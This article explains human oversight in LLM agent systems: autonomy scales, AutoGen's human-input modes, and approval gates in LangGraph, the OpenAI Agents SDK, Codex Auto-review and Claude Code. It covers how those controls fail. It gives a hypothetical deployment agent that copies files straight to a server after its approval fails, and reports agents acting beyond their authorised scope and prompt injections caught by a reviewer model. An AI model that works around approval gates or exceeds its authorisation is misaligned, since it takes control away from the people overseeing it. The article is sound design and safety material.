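# Human involvement in LLM agent systems, from supervised development to fully automated operation

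## What does it mean to have a human in an agent's loop?

An LLM agent is a language model that works towards a goal over several steps. At each step, it requests an action, reads the result, and uses that result to choose the next action. It acts through tools, which are outside functions such as a code runner, a file editor or an email client, and each request to run one is a tool call. Software built from agents can hold every tool call until a person accepts it, hold only a few, or run from start to finish without waiting for anybody. Engineers describe the person as in, on, or out of the loop, where the loop is the agent's cycle of acting and reading results.

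Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, report that "agent" has no widely accepted definition. Of the two company definitions they present, OpenAI's describes "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's is based on a model directing its own processes and tool use. Most production systems include points where a person can step in, according to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that surrounds models, although the word "independently" in OpenAI's definition makes an agent that stops for permission sound defective.

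*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the term "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation, the human was there to prevent unintended harm; in the debate over autonomous weapons, to authorise consequential actions; and in machine learning, to supply feedback for training. Someone who clicks "accept" on a coding agent's command may be doing all three at once. That person is usually also the customer, who wants the job finished, and the paper bases its argument on this double role of user and overseer.

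### One code change, run three ways

Suppose an online shop has a bug that lets customers apply the same discount code twice, and a developer asks a team of agents to fix it. A coding agent reads the shop's files and edits the checkout code. A testing agent writes tests, runs them and sends any failures back to the coding agent. When the tests pass, a deployment agent merges the change and releases it to customers. A multi-agent framework is the library that carries messages between these agents, and sometimes between agents and people.

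The team acts on the outside world only through tool calls, which differ in how much damage they can do. Reading a file breaks nothing, and the developer can reverse a bad edit in seconds. A bad release may overcharge customers before anyone rolls it back, and if the fix includes a clean-up of old discount records, those records may be impossible to recover.

With a human in the loop, some of those calls wait for approval. The framework pauses before the release, shows the developer the edited lines and the test results, and sends nothing to the servers until the developer accepts. With a human on the loop, the agents release the fix as soon as the tests pass, while the developer watches a dashboard and can interrupt. In fully automated operation, no call waits for approval, and the developer might read the log the next morning.

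*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) draws nearly the same lines, though its "out of the loop" still allows occasional guidance. In the public collection of agent loops that it examines, 36 percent include human approval, mostly where an action is destructive, financial, external or in production. The release step is therefore where one would expect a gate. (The figure counts loops with an approval step in their design. It gives no idea how often a person actually gets asked.)

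### Four choices

The three labels compress several decisions that a designer can make separately.

Systems differ in when a person is involved. *Externalization in LLM Agents* lists three common patterns: approval before an action runs, review after it has run, and escalation, where the agents work alone until a risk signal appears. An edit that touches payment data could be such a signal. AutoGen, a widely used multi-agent framework, controls much of this choice through a single setting with the values ALWAYS, TERMINATE and NEVER.

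Designers must also decide what the agent should ask the person about. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests sorting actions by whether they can be reversed, how far their effects reach, what they cost, how new they are in that context, and how confident the agent is that it has understood the request. By those criteria, the agent should ask the developer about the release and the record deletions, but probably never about the file reads.

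What the person can do is a separate question. A developer may be able to answer a question, correct the work, veto an action, or take over and finish by hand, and the interface has to support each of these. If it only lets them accept or refuse, a developer who thinks the fix is right but the tests are too weak can object only by refusing the whole release.

The design choice that gets the least attention is what happens if nobody replies. *SemaClaw* (2026), a design for personal agents, pauses the run at the tool call and stores the pending request, with the tool's name, the proposed arguments and the reason for the call, so the session survives a delay of any length. Questions from the agent go through the same channel and also wait. This is the cautious option, but it leaves the discount bug live all weekend if the developer is away. A designer could instead have an unanswered request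 be refused, passed to a colleague, or accepted after an hour. Acceptance by default deserves suspicion because it replaces required approval with a chance to object, which moves the person from in the loop to on the loop when apparently no one is watching.

*A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) divides the problem differently, into when, who, what and where. "Where" means the channel that carries the request. "Who" is a useful addition, since the developer who asked for the fix may have no authority over payments. The scheme has no separate category for what happens when the human doesn't respond.

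These choices vary independently, so systems are hard to rank by human involvement. A framework that interrupts the developer forty times and accepts only yes or no may give them less influence than one that interrupts once, before the release, and lets them rewrite anything.

### What the person contributes

Human input also serves different purposes. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguish supplying information, giving feedback and taking control in their survey, *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems*. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the same division in *HAS-Bench*, a benchmark for systems that mix people and agents, with clarification acting on the input, feedback on the output, and control on the action.

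In the shop example, clarification establishes what the developer meant, such as whether the checkout should block only a repeated discount code or also two different codes on one order. Feedback is about what the agents have produced, for example telling them that the new software rounds prices wrongly. Control includes deciding whether the release happens and performing any step that requires a password only the developer has. Either side can start any of these exchanges. The coding agent may ask about combined discount codes, or the developer may notice the ambiguity and clarify it unprompted.

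Feedback is the broadest of these categories. Zou and colleagues divide it into ratings, direct corrections, guidance such as a demonstration, and implicit signals that the agent infers from what a user does. A developer can rate a coding agent's work with one click, but the rating doesn't show what was wrong. Correcting a line takes longer but makes the fault much clearer. Comments that arrive after the task can improve the next release, but they don't help customers who have already used the current one.

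A worked example from Wu and colleagues suggests that an approval gate does not make up for a missing clarification. The task is to rebook an airline passenger onto the cheapest economy flights on the following day, but the agent's opening instructions leave out the cabin. With no human involvement, the agent keeps the original business cabin without asking and changes the booking without authorisation. A person who saw only a request to "update the reservation" could easily have approved the same mistake. When agent and person work as equal partners, the agent asks about the cabin, shows the candidate flights, gets permission and books correctly. A more human-led version also succeeds, but the agent seeks authorisation even to read the booking, and the conversation takes 50 percent more turns. Wu and colleagues chose this task to illustrate their design, so it can't show how common the pattern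 is.

### Two scales, numbered in opposite directions

Several research groups have tried to rank degrees of human involvement. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names five levels, each after the user's role.

At level 1 the user is an operator, who does the planning and calls on the agent for particular jobs. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who shares the planning and work with the agent and can edit its output or take over at any point. At level 3 the user is a consultant, who gives expertise and preferences to an agent that does most of the planning and execution, and who may have to request changes instead of making them. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck, lacks a credential or needs approval for a consequential action. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can only read the activity logs and press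 an emergency off switch.

The consultant and approver levels are the easiest to confuse. Feng and colleagues give the example of a research agent about to write up its findings. At level 3, with the user as consultant, the agent may ask what the report should be like, while at level 4 it has already picked a format and asks the user to approve it. As of June 2025, they placed Microsoft Copilot at level 1, Gemini Deep Research at level 3 and the coding agent Devin at level 4, though a product's level can change whenever its maker changes the defaults.

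The Human Agency Scale rates tasks by how much human involvement they need. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) devised it in *Future of Work with AI Agents* for a survey that asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations how much collaboration with an AI system a given task would need to be done effectively. The levels run from H1, where the agent handles the task alone, to H5, where it cannot function without continuous human involvement. Wu and colleagues adapt the scale for setting up systems, relabelling the levels A1 to A5 and turning each into a working configuration with its own prompt, triggers and limits on the person's authority.

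The table pairs the two ladders, using the discount bug. The match is approximate, particularly in the middle.

| What happens in the shop | User role (autonomy level) | Human Agency Scale |
|---|---|---|
| The agents fix and release alone; the developer has logs and an off switch | Observer (L5) | A1, full automation |
| The agents stop only for a missing password or for the release itself | Approver (L4) | A2, minimal human input |
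| The agents plan and write the fix, and consult the developer on which discounts may combine | Consultant (L3) | Between A2 and A3 |
| The developer and the agents divide the coding and can take over each other's work | Collaborator (L2) | A3, equal partnership |
| The developer plans and leads; the agents help on request | Operator (L1) | A4, agent-assisted, to A5, human-driven |

The two scales run in opposite directions. L5 means the most autonomy for the agent, while A5 means the most involvement for the person, so "a level 5 system" is too ambiguous to be useful unless the speaker names the scale. Shao and colleagues state that higher levels are "not inherently better", and Feng and colleagues make the same point about autonomy.

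The word "user" creates a subtler mismatch. For Feng and colleagues, a user is whoever issues the initial request, which can be another agent. If the coding agent calls the deployment agent and then approves its release, the deployment agent is running at level 4 with an approver in place, even though no human is involved. On the Human Agency Scale, the same release is A1.

Both ladders belong to a tradition older than language models. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits automation into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Wu and colleagues cite it as a basis for their channels of clarification, feedback and control. The five user roles broadly resemble it, but Feng, McDonald and Zhang do not cite it. The 2000 paper also used a ten-step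 scale, on which one step lets the machine act unless a person vetoes the action within a limited time, so the problem of the silent approver dates back to at least 2000. Because each function can be automated to a different degree, a single-number ladder may not describe a whole system. The shop, for example, could completely automate the analysis of test failures and still leave every release to a person.

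### Is autonomy a setting?

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. They argue that a developer can choose that extent while holding the model, the tools and the environment fixed, so greater capability does not by itself make an agent more autonomous. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs in the background all day without supervision.

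The shop example supports them. Adding a rule that makes the release wait for the developer moves the team from level 5 to level 4, even though the agents are still just as good at programming. Conversely, a mediocre model can run unattended on a small, well-defined job. *Externalization in LLM Agents* takes a similar view from an engineering perspective, treating autonomy as a parameter of the surrounding software that can be adjusted for each task and tool.

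The separation is clearest where software enforces the gate. It is less clear where the agent has to judge when to ask, as it does at level 3 and often at level 4. If the coding agent does not recognise that its clean-up permanently deletes records, it will not ask the developer, whatever role the designer intended the developer to have. Recognising a consequential action is a capability, and Feng and colleagues list it among their open questions. They also acknowledge that capability and environment "can clearly influence autonomy".

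Their proposed measurement depends more directly on the agent's capability. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if it reaches a chosen success threshold it counts as level 5. If it falls short, a standby user adds approvals, then consultation, and so on down the levels until the agent passes. With a stronger model, the same system with the same settings may pass with less help and receive a higher level. The procedure therefore measures how much help an agent needs, rather than how much its designer makes it accept. The distinction would matter if, as the three authors also suggest, outside bodies issued certificates capping an agent's autonomy.

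The effect of having a human in the loop also depends on what that person does. The published version of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* compares an agent that can earn money entirely on its own with one that fails alone but succeeds once a user gives a simple approval, and concludes that the two carry similar risks. An approval step lowers the risk only to the extent that the person sometimes refuses. If the developer accepts every release without reading it, the system is still configured to have an approver, but it runs much as it would with an observer who never opens the logs.

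## How does a human-input setting work in a multi-agent framework?

Researchers at Microsoft and three universities released AutoGen as open-source software in 2023. Its `human_input_mode` parameter controls when to involve a person and can be set to NEVER, TERMINATE or ALWAYS. Most of the mechanism is in a single function, so readers can trace exactly what happens to a message under each setting. The three names are less clear than they look, and AutoGen's successors have mostly replaced them.

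### Agents that reply by themselves

*AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) builds its framework from one kind of component, the conversable agent. Each agent has a role, keeps a history of its messages, and can send messages to other agents and answer theirs. Its answers can come from a language model, a tool, a person, or a mix of these. AutoGen provides two ready-made versions. In an assistant agent, a language model writes the replies. A user proxy agent stands in for the user by passing on what a person types, and it can also run code or function calls that an assistant has proposed. In the shop with the discount bug, the assistant would write a patch, and the user proxy would run it and send back any error messages.

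Two agents can converse without a central program directing them. Each automatically replies to the messages it receives from the other until some condition ends the exchange. With more agents, a group chat manager can pick the next speaker and broadcast that agent's message to the rest.

In AutoGen, the human-input component sits in front of the automatic reply and can intercept each incoming message, according to the official tutorial. In the source code of AG2, a volunteer-run continuation of AutoGen, each agent tries a list of reply functions in order and stops at the first one that produces an answer. The human-input check comes first, followed by function and tool calls, then running code, then asking the language model.

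This order matters most for a user proxy, because the person sees any code in the assistant's message before the proxy runs it. But the setting applies to whole messages, so it treats code that prints a list the same as code that deletes the shop's old discount records. Approval for particular tool calls needs a separate mechanism.

### What happens when a message arrives

The human-input check depends on two facts about the conversation, apart from the mode itself.

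One condition is whether the incoming message is a termination message. The developer supplies a test for this, such as whether the text contains a certain word. In AG2's code, the default test accepts only a message consisting of the single word "TERMINATE". AutoGen's built-in assistant has instructions to reply with that word when it has completed all its tasks, so in an ordinary set-up the language model's output determines when the work is treated as finished.

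The other is whether the agent has reached its limit on consecutive automatic replies. The agent counts these separately for each sender, and the default limit in AG2 is 100.

| Incoming message | NEVER | TERMINATE | ALWAYS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary message, limit not reached | Automatic reply | Automatic reply | Asks the person; Enter gives an automatic reply |
| Ordinary message, limit reached | Conversation ends | Asks the person; Enter gives an automatic reply | Asks the person; Enter gives an automatic reply |
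| Termination message | Conversation ends | Asks the person; Enter ends the conversation | Asks the person; Enter ends the conversation |

In the cases where the table shows the agent asking for input, the person can also type a reply, which replaces the automatic one, or type "exit" to end the conversation. Pressing Enter continues the conversation after an ordinary message but ends it after a termination message. In TERMINATE mode, the prompt no longer offers the option to skip once a termination message has arrived. In ALWAYS mode, the prompt stays the same, so it still offers to "skip and use auto-reply" even when pressing Enter would end the conversation.

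The counter returns to zero when the person types a reply, when the conversation ends, and when a new one starts. Pressing Enter doesn't reset it. The automatic reply that follows adds one to the count, so the agent stays over its limit and, in TERMINATE mode, asks for input again at the next message. A person who keeps pressing Enter past the limit is therefore close to working in ALWAYS mode. Typing "carry on" instead allows another hundred automatic replies. I doubt many people would guess from the prompt that they have to type something to let the agents continue without interruption.

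### Seven guesses at the number 53

The AutoGen tutorial shows the modes with a guessing game. One agent has the number 53 in its instructions and replies "too high" or "too low" to another agent's guesses. The agent with the number runs in TERMINATE mode with a limit of one automatic reply, and its termination condition is met when an incoming message contains "53". The guessing agent runs in NEVER mode.

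| Guess | Counter when the guess arrives | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | The agent, automatically |
| 75 | 1 | The person |
| 60 | 0 | The agent, automatically |
| 55 | 1 | The person |
| 52 | 0 | The agent, automatically |
| 54 | 1 | The person |
| 53 | 0 | Nobody; the termination test succeeds |

The counter is at zero when the first guess arrives, so the agent answers "too low" by itself and the counter rises to one. That is the limit, so the next guess, 75, goes to the person, who types that it is too high. The person's reply resets the counter, and the pattern repeats.

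The person's messages go out under the agent's name. The guessing agent receives "It is too high my friend" in the same form as the automatic answers. Someone reading the printed conversation can tell them apart, because a line reading "USING AUTO REPLY" comes before each automatic answer and is missing before the person's. (AG2's code does store human inputs separately in the result of the chat.)

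According to AG2's code, the guess of 53 should also trigger a prompt, because TERMINATE mode requests human input before ending a conversation. The person could then have typed another message and kept the game going. The tutorial's printed conversation omits all the prompts, so a reader could easily conclude that the game stopped by itself.

Human input contributes very little here. The same game in NEVER mode also takes seven guesses, and the person's last hint, "Almost there!", comes when 53 is the only number left. The example is useful because it shows how a reply limit assigns messages by count, regardless of their content, which is why 75 goes to the person and 50 to the agent.

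### Consequences that are easy to miss

When a user proxy in ALWAYS mode receives proposed code, pressing Enter lets the proxy run it. Typing anything instead, even "yes" or "looks good, go ahead", cancels the run and sends the text to the assistant. If the proposed message contains tool calls, typing text also makes AG2 return "USER INTERRUPTED" as the result of each one. The assistant may well propose the action again, but the developer then has to press Enter to approve it.

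ALWAYS mode ignores the limit on automatic replies. This is reasonable if the limit is meant to bring in a person who is otherwise absent, but it means the limit can't also cap spending, because a developer who keeps pressing Enter can go past it indefinitely. Microsoft's *Terminating Conversations Between Agents* describes another parameter, `max_turns`, which caps the length of the whole conversation.

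TERMINATE mode lets a person continue a conversation that seemed to be over. Suppose the coding agent announces that it has fixed the discount bug. The developer can reply that the checkout now rounds prices wrongly, and the agent resumes work with a fresh allowance of automatic replies. This is probably the mode's best use, since the person can review the finished work without being interrupted earlier. The drawback is that the function has no branch for a person who never answers, so a job that someone leaves running overnight can reach its end and wait at a prompt until morning.

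The defaults also differ by type of agent. A plain conversable agent starts in TERMINATE mode and an assistant agent starts in NEVER mode, according to AG2's reference pages. The *UserProxyAgent* page lists ALWAYS as the user proxy's default, with no language model and with code execution switched on. Replacing one type of agent with another can therefore change how much supervision a system has, even if nobody changes the setting explicitly.

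Each agent has its own human-input mode. In the shop, the coding and testing agents could run in NEVER mode while a user proxy in the same group chat runs in ALWAYS mode. Wu, Bansal and colleagues turned an autonomous mathematics solver into a supervised one by changing only its user proxy's mode. Determining whether a system has a human in the loop therefore requires checking every agent's mode and which messages reach the supervised agents.

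An example in *Human in the Loop*, a tutorial for the older version of AG2, shows why the second check matters. A finance agent reviews payments and has instructions to ask a human if the amount exceeds $10,000, the vendor is unusual or the memo is vague. The human's agent runs in ALWAYS mode. In the sample output, the finance agent flags a $12,000 payment to Acme Corp but approves $4,000 to CyberSins Ltd. by itself. The person sees all three payments in the list, but two are already marked "Approved automatically". ALWAYS mode guaranteed a prompt for every message that reached the human's agent, but the finance agent still decided which payments needed approval.

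### What became of AutoGen

AutoGen's three modes already appear in documentation from when Microsoft kept AutoGen inside FLAML, a library for automated machine learning. After AutoGen became a separate project, Microsoft redesigned it in version 0.4, which VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern* dates to January 2025. Volunteers continued the original design as AG2, which its project page describes as "formerly AutoGen".

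In October 2025 Microsoft merged AutoGen with Semantic Kernel, its other agent library, to form the Microsoft Agent Framework. Microsoft's *AutoGen Update* said that AutoGen would still get critical bug fixes and security patches but no significant new features. By August 2026 the project page, Microsoft's *AutoGen*, described it as "community managed going forward", which makes it less clear who would supply a security patch. The Agent Framework reached version 1.0 on 3 April 2026, when Microsoft (2026) committed to stable interfaces and long-term support.

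AG2's volunteers similarly rewrote the framework for version 1.0 and put the older code, now called AG2 Classic, into maintenance mode.

| Software | Status in late 2026 | How a person takes part |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, original design | Superseded; AutoGen as a whole is in maintenance mode | A mode on each agent |
| AutoGen 0.4 and later | Maintenance mode | A user proxy in the team, or feedback between runs |
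| AG2 Classic | Maintenance mode | A mode on each agent |
| AG2 1.0 and later | Current version | A tool pauses and asks a question |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Current version, with long-term support | A step in the workflow sends a request and waits |

Plenty of example code still sets `human_input_mode`, but a developer starting today with either of the current frameworks would meet a different design.

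### Input during a run or between runs

In the redesigned AutoGen, a person joins the team through a user proxy, which the developer adds to the list of agents. In a round-robin team, the proxy's turn comes up in a fixed order. In a team with a selector, either a language model following a prompt or a function chooses the next speaker, and therefore when the person gets to speak.

Microsoft's *Human in the Loop* warns that the call to the user proxy blocks the whole team until the person responds, leaving the team in an unstable state that the application can't save or resume. Microsoft therefore recommends this method only for short interactions, such as clicking a button to approve something. If the shop's developer has gone home for the weekend, the program has to keep running until Monday, and a crash before then loses the work.

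The alternative is to let the run end and use the person's feedback as the input to the next run, however much later that starts. The application saves the team's state in between. A developer can set a maximum number of turns, after which the team stops. When it resumes, the next agent in order continues with the same conversation history. A developer can also set a handoff condition, which stops the team when an agent passes the task to the user. In Microsoft's example, a user asks an agent without any weather tools about the weather in New York. The agent hands the task to the user and the run ends. The user supplies the answer, "sunny", as the input to a second run, and the agent continues from there.

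The turn limit works even if the agent is confused, but it may stop the team when there is no need for human input. A handoff is well timed only if the agent recognises that it needs help. This dependence on the agent's judgement also complicates the idea of autonomy as a setting.

### Requests that outlast the program

AutoGen's teams can take human input through the user proxy or the handoff condition, but AutoGen can't pause in the middle of a run and save its place. Microsoft's migration guide overstates this limitation when it claims that the teams have no built-in way to pause for human input.

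The Agent Framework makes requests for human input part of the workflow. A workflow is a graph of steps, each of which may be an agent, an ordinary function or a smaller workflow. Any step can send the application a request that specifies the kind of reply needed. The application shows the request to a person and sends back the reply, which the framework delivers to the step that made the request.

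Microsoft's current documentation explains this with another guessing game, in which the person guesses and the program judges. The hidden number is 42 and the first guess is 25. The judging step finds the guess too low, sends a request containing the hint "below", and waits for a whole number. In the Python version, the application collects the person's next guess and passes it in with a new call to the workflow. The workflow can therefore request input partway through its work and receive it between calls, so developers largely avoid the choice that AutoGen forced on them.

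This game waits until the person responds, because the judging step has no automatic guess to use. In AutoGen's game, the person could always press Enter to let the agent answer by itself. Microsoft's *Requests and Responses* notes that a workflow can pause indefinitely. If the developer has switched on checkpoints, which are saved copies of the workflow's progress, each one includes the unanswered requests. After a restart, the framework issues those requests again, and the application must wait for them before it can answer.

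Some ready-made team patterns have their own rules about when to involve a person. In the handoff pattern, the workflow pauses and asks the user for input when an agent finishes its turn without passing the task to another agent (Microsoft, 2026). In AutoGen's weather example, by contrast, the agent had to take a deliberate step to reach the user. Another pattern, Magentic, can ask a person to review the plan before work starts and to step in when the team stalls. A stall is a better reason to interrupt someone than a count of replies, though it still relies on the software detecting that the team is stuck.

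### When nobody answers

AG2 1.0 moves the request for human input into the tool. For example, a function that is about to run a database query can pause and ask the person whether to continue. The developer supplies a function, called a hook, that connects this question to a terminal, a web page or another channel. The question has no time limit unless the developer sets one.

The current edition of AG2's *Human in the Loop* explains what happens when a request for human input goes unanswered. If the developer has connected no hook, the hook fails, or the time limit passes, AG2 raises an error that ends the agent's turn, and a tool that was waiting for approval does not run. However, if a user is connected through a compatible web interface, a missing hook leaves the question open for a later run to answer. When a sub-agent's question goes unanswered, the turn of the agent that delegated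 the work fails too.

AG2 instead shows ordinary tool errors to the model and lets it decide what to do. A failed approval ends the turn because a model that treats it as an ordinary tool error may try to get the same result another way. In the shop, a deployment agent that could not get its release approved might try copying the files directly to the server. Ending the turn prevents this, at least until someone starts another turn. A developer can override this behavior by catching the error inside the tool or by having the hook return a refusal when the approval queue is unavailable.

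A model can request several tool calls at once. When an unanswered question ends the turn, AG2 stops the other calls in the batch, but it cannot stop an ordinary synchronous function that has already started. If the deployment agent requests the release and the clean-up of old discount records together, and only the release asks for approval, the clean-up may continue deleting records after the turn has ended. AG2 discards the function's result, so the model receives no record of what the function did. The documentation advises developers to make such tools cancellable or to ask for approval before the side effect begins.

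## How do systems decide which actions need a person's approval?

AutoGen's human-input modes apply to whole messages, whereas newer frameworks can require approval for particular actions. In the shop, the developer can require approval for the release tool alone. The release then waits at an approval gate until a person accepts, changes or refuses the call, while the agents' other calls run without interrupting anyone.

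Gates make prompts rarer, and each prompt can show the exact call and its arguments. Unlike a conversation-level mode, gates need a way to determine which calls to hold. This can be a written rule, an estimate of the possible damage, the agent's own uncertainty, or a second model that approves or blocks calls in the person's place. Most products combine these methods.

### From proposal to resumption

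LangGraph is a framework for building agents as graphs of steps, called nodes. A developer places a call to a function named `interrupt` wherever the program should stop. In the shop, that would be inside the release tool, just before the code that changes the servers. LangChain, the company that makes LangGraph, documents the mechanism in detail, and for the shop it would work like this:

1. The deployment agent proposes a tool call to release the checkout fix.
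2. The tool starts, reaches `interrupt`, and LangGraph suspends the run. The function carries a payload, which could contain the edited lines and the test results.
3. A component called a checkpointer writes the state of the run to storage under a thread ID. In production the storage would normally be a database.
4. The application receives the payload and shows it to the developer.
5. The developer accepts, edits or refuses the call.
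6. The application calls the graph again with the same thread ID and the developer's answer, which becomes the return value of `interrupt`. The rest of the tool then acts on it.

The thread ID matters because a new one starts an empty run with no record of the pending release. Developers can also specify the required form of an answer, such as a yes or no, a note and an amount of money, and LangGraph then rejects any reply that doesn't fit.

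In the OpenAI Agents SDK, a library for building agents, developers set the approval rule in the tool's definition. The `needs_approval` setting can require approval for every call, or it can be a function that examines each call and decides. In an example from the SDK guide, cancelling an order always needs approval, while sending an email needs it only if the subject line mentions a refund. When a call needs approval and nobody has already decided on it, the SDK pauses and returns a list of pending calls, each with the agent's name, the tool and the arguments. The application records a decision for each and resumes from the saved state.

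OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* tells developers to resume the same run instead of starting a new user turn. If a typed "yes" started a new turn, the model would have to propose the release again, as in AutoGen, perhaps with different arguments.

LangGraph lets the person edit a call before it runs, whereas the SDK guide describes only approval and rejection. An approval or rejection can apply to a single call or to all later calls to that tool. Approving all later calls makes sense for the test runner, but it would let the release tool run without further approval.

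The SDK's approval gates also work across agents. According to OpenAI, if a coordinating agent calls the deployment agent as a tool, the release awaiting approval appears on the coordinating agent's run, so the developer doesn't have to watch each agent separately. Starting the deployment agent can also require approval, so one job may produce two prompts.

### What can go wrong during the wait

When a person answers, LangGraph runs the whole node again from the beginning rather than resuming at the line where it stopped. This time `interrupt` returns the answer instead of pausing. Any code before the gate therefore runs twice. If the release tool creates a billing record and then asks for approval, the shop ends up with two records. LangChain advises developers to put such actions after the gate or in a separate node, or to write them so that repeating them changes nothing. A failure after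 the gate can cause the same problem, since a retry may repeat an action that had already succeeded.

When a node has several approval gates, LangGraph matches answers to questions by their order. If the code skips a question on the second pass, the developer's "yes" about the release could be applied to the deletion of old discount records.

Conditions may also have changed while the request waited. LangChain recommends rereading prices, stock levels or policies after a long pause, before making the change. The software may have changed too, so OpenAI suggests storing a version marker with each saved run to keep an old request from resuming with new tool definitions.

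If nobody answers an approval request, LangGraph waits indefinitely. Cloudflare gives the example of an expense claim that waits up to seven days for approval. For authorised security testing, OpenAI recommends that systems "fail closed", meaning that the action does not run if the review times out. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, applies the same principle to commands that would delete a home directory or another critical folder. In auto mode, the person has two minutes to answer in the terminal, after which Claude Code denies the command and the agent carries on without it. Pressing any key stops the countdown. After three unanswered prompts, Claude Code immediately denies further deletions of this kind until the person sends a new message. This prevents both indefinite waits and unapproved actions, at least when the agent can do without the action.

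### Fixed rules

The simplest trigger is a rule about a tool, a file path or the text of a command. In Claude Code, allow rules let a matching call run, ask rules force a prompt, and deny rules block the call, even in the mode that skips permission prompts. Rules are predictable, take little compute to check, and don't depend on a model's judgement.

Many limits that people care about don't fit such a rule, however. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules that developers wrote in prose in CLAUDE.md, the file of project instructions for Claude Code. An automated classifier found a matching built-in control for 16.6 percent of them, which is too high, since human annotators agreed with only about a third of its matches. A permission pattern can protect a named file, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets", because that depends on what the file contains. Similarly, the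 shop can hold every release, but a pattern can't hold only the releases that would change what customers pay.

People also write rules that are far too broad. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of internal users at OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". Since a Python program can do almost anything, such a rule lets an agent take almost any action without approval.

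### Estimating the damage

A system can hold the calls that would do the most harm or be hardest to undo until a person approves them. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani (2026) considers reversibility, how soon an error would be noticed, and what would prove the work correct. By those standards, risk depends on the circumstances as well as the tool. An agent rewriting payment code with strong tests and an easy rollback may need less supervision than one writing documentation that nobody can check.

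The text of a command may not reveal its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a routine command that clears out old build files and recompiles a program. In one project it deletes only files that the build can recreate, but in another with different build instructions it deletes the source code and its history, and a person looking at the prompt would see the same command in both cases.

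Caper runs a command before deciding whether to approve it. It takes a snapshot of the agent's container, executes the command with the network switched off, and records which files changed, what the command printed and whether it tried to connect to anything. An approver model then judges a short report of these effects against the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason.

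Caper's runs ended in harm on 6.7 percent of 682 tasks from the SABER benchmark, compared with 14.8 to 21.2 percent for six existing systems. The gap was wider on 102 tasks where the damage came from a tool that the command invoked, with harm in 7.8 percent of runs for Caper and 35.3 to 94.1 percent for the others. Caper blocked only 1 percent of 102 harmless counterparts to these tasks. Each system attempted each task only once, which makes small differences unreliable, but the differences in harm here are large.

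Restoring a snapshot undoes local changes, but it can't unsend an email or refund a customer's card. A system therefore often can't rehearse the actions that people most want to approve.

### The agent's own uncertainty

An agent may also stop because it doesn't know what the user wants. The coding agent couldn't determine from any tool pattern whether "old discount records" includes last year's, which the accountants still need. It could resolve this by asking the user, but only if it noticed that the request was ambiguous.

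An agent's uncertainty is a useful extra trigger for requesting approval, but it shouldn't be the only one, because agents often guess when their instructions leave something out. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 128 maintenance tasks, including cancelling jobs and deleting old branches, to Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. In the 32 requests that named their target, the agents almost never proposed an action outside the permitted scope. In the 32 that gave only a range of tickets to work from, Claude Code did so in 38 percent of requests, Codex in 63 percent and Qwen Code in 34 percent.

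### A second model as approver

With an automated approver, a model or rule decides whether to allow an action, and a person hears about it only if something goes wrong. In Codex's version, Auto-review, the agent's commands run without approval as long as they stay inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that the operating system enforces. When the agent needs to act outside the sandbox, a separate Codex agent decides whether to allow it.

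Trębacz and colleagues report a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to an automated reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times.

The reviewer described in OpenAI's *Auto-review* should deny actions such as sending private data to untrusted destinations and destructive actions with a significant risk of irreversible damage, but it can approve a high-risk action if the user has authorised it clearly enough. In synthetic tests, it denied 90.3 percent of actions that went too far in pursuit of the user's goal and 99.3 percent of actions caused by prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The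 prompt injection figure covers only three categories of attack, and it falls to 90.2 percent when the test includes destructive deletions and tampering with data. Trębacz and colleagues published no case counts for these tests, and they caution that the reviewer can't guarantee security or protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

### Claude Code's permission modes

Claude Code's approval settings range from a prompt before most actions to almost no prompts. The table is based on Anthropic's current documentation.

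| Mode | What runs without a check | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | File reads in the project and read-only commands | A person decides |
| Accept edits | The same, plus edits and common file commands inside the project | A person decides |
| Plan | Reading and exploring; the agent may not edit source files | The classifier reviews shell commands, or a person does if auto mode is unavailable |
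| Auto | Most reads, and edits inside the project | The classifier allows or blocks |
| Don't ask | Whatever Manual would run without asking, plus pre-approved tools | Claude Code blocks them |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | A few exceptional actions still bring a prompt or a refusal |

In plan mode, the agent studies the code and proposes a plan before changing anything. The user can edit, reject or approve the plan. After approving it, the user chooses whether to continue in auto mode or check each edit by hand. In the shop example, the developer could learn from the plan that the fix includes deleting old records. Users can approve a plan without inspecting every command that follows, so plan mode works best for catching mistakes in the approach.

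Bypass mode, which users can start with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` flag, offers no protection against prompt injection or accidents. Anthropic recommends it only for isolated environments, such as a container without internet access.

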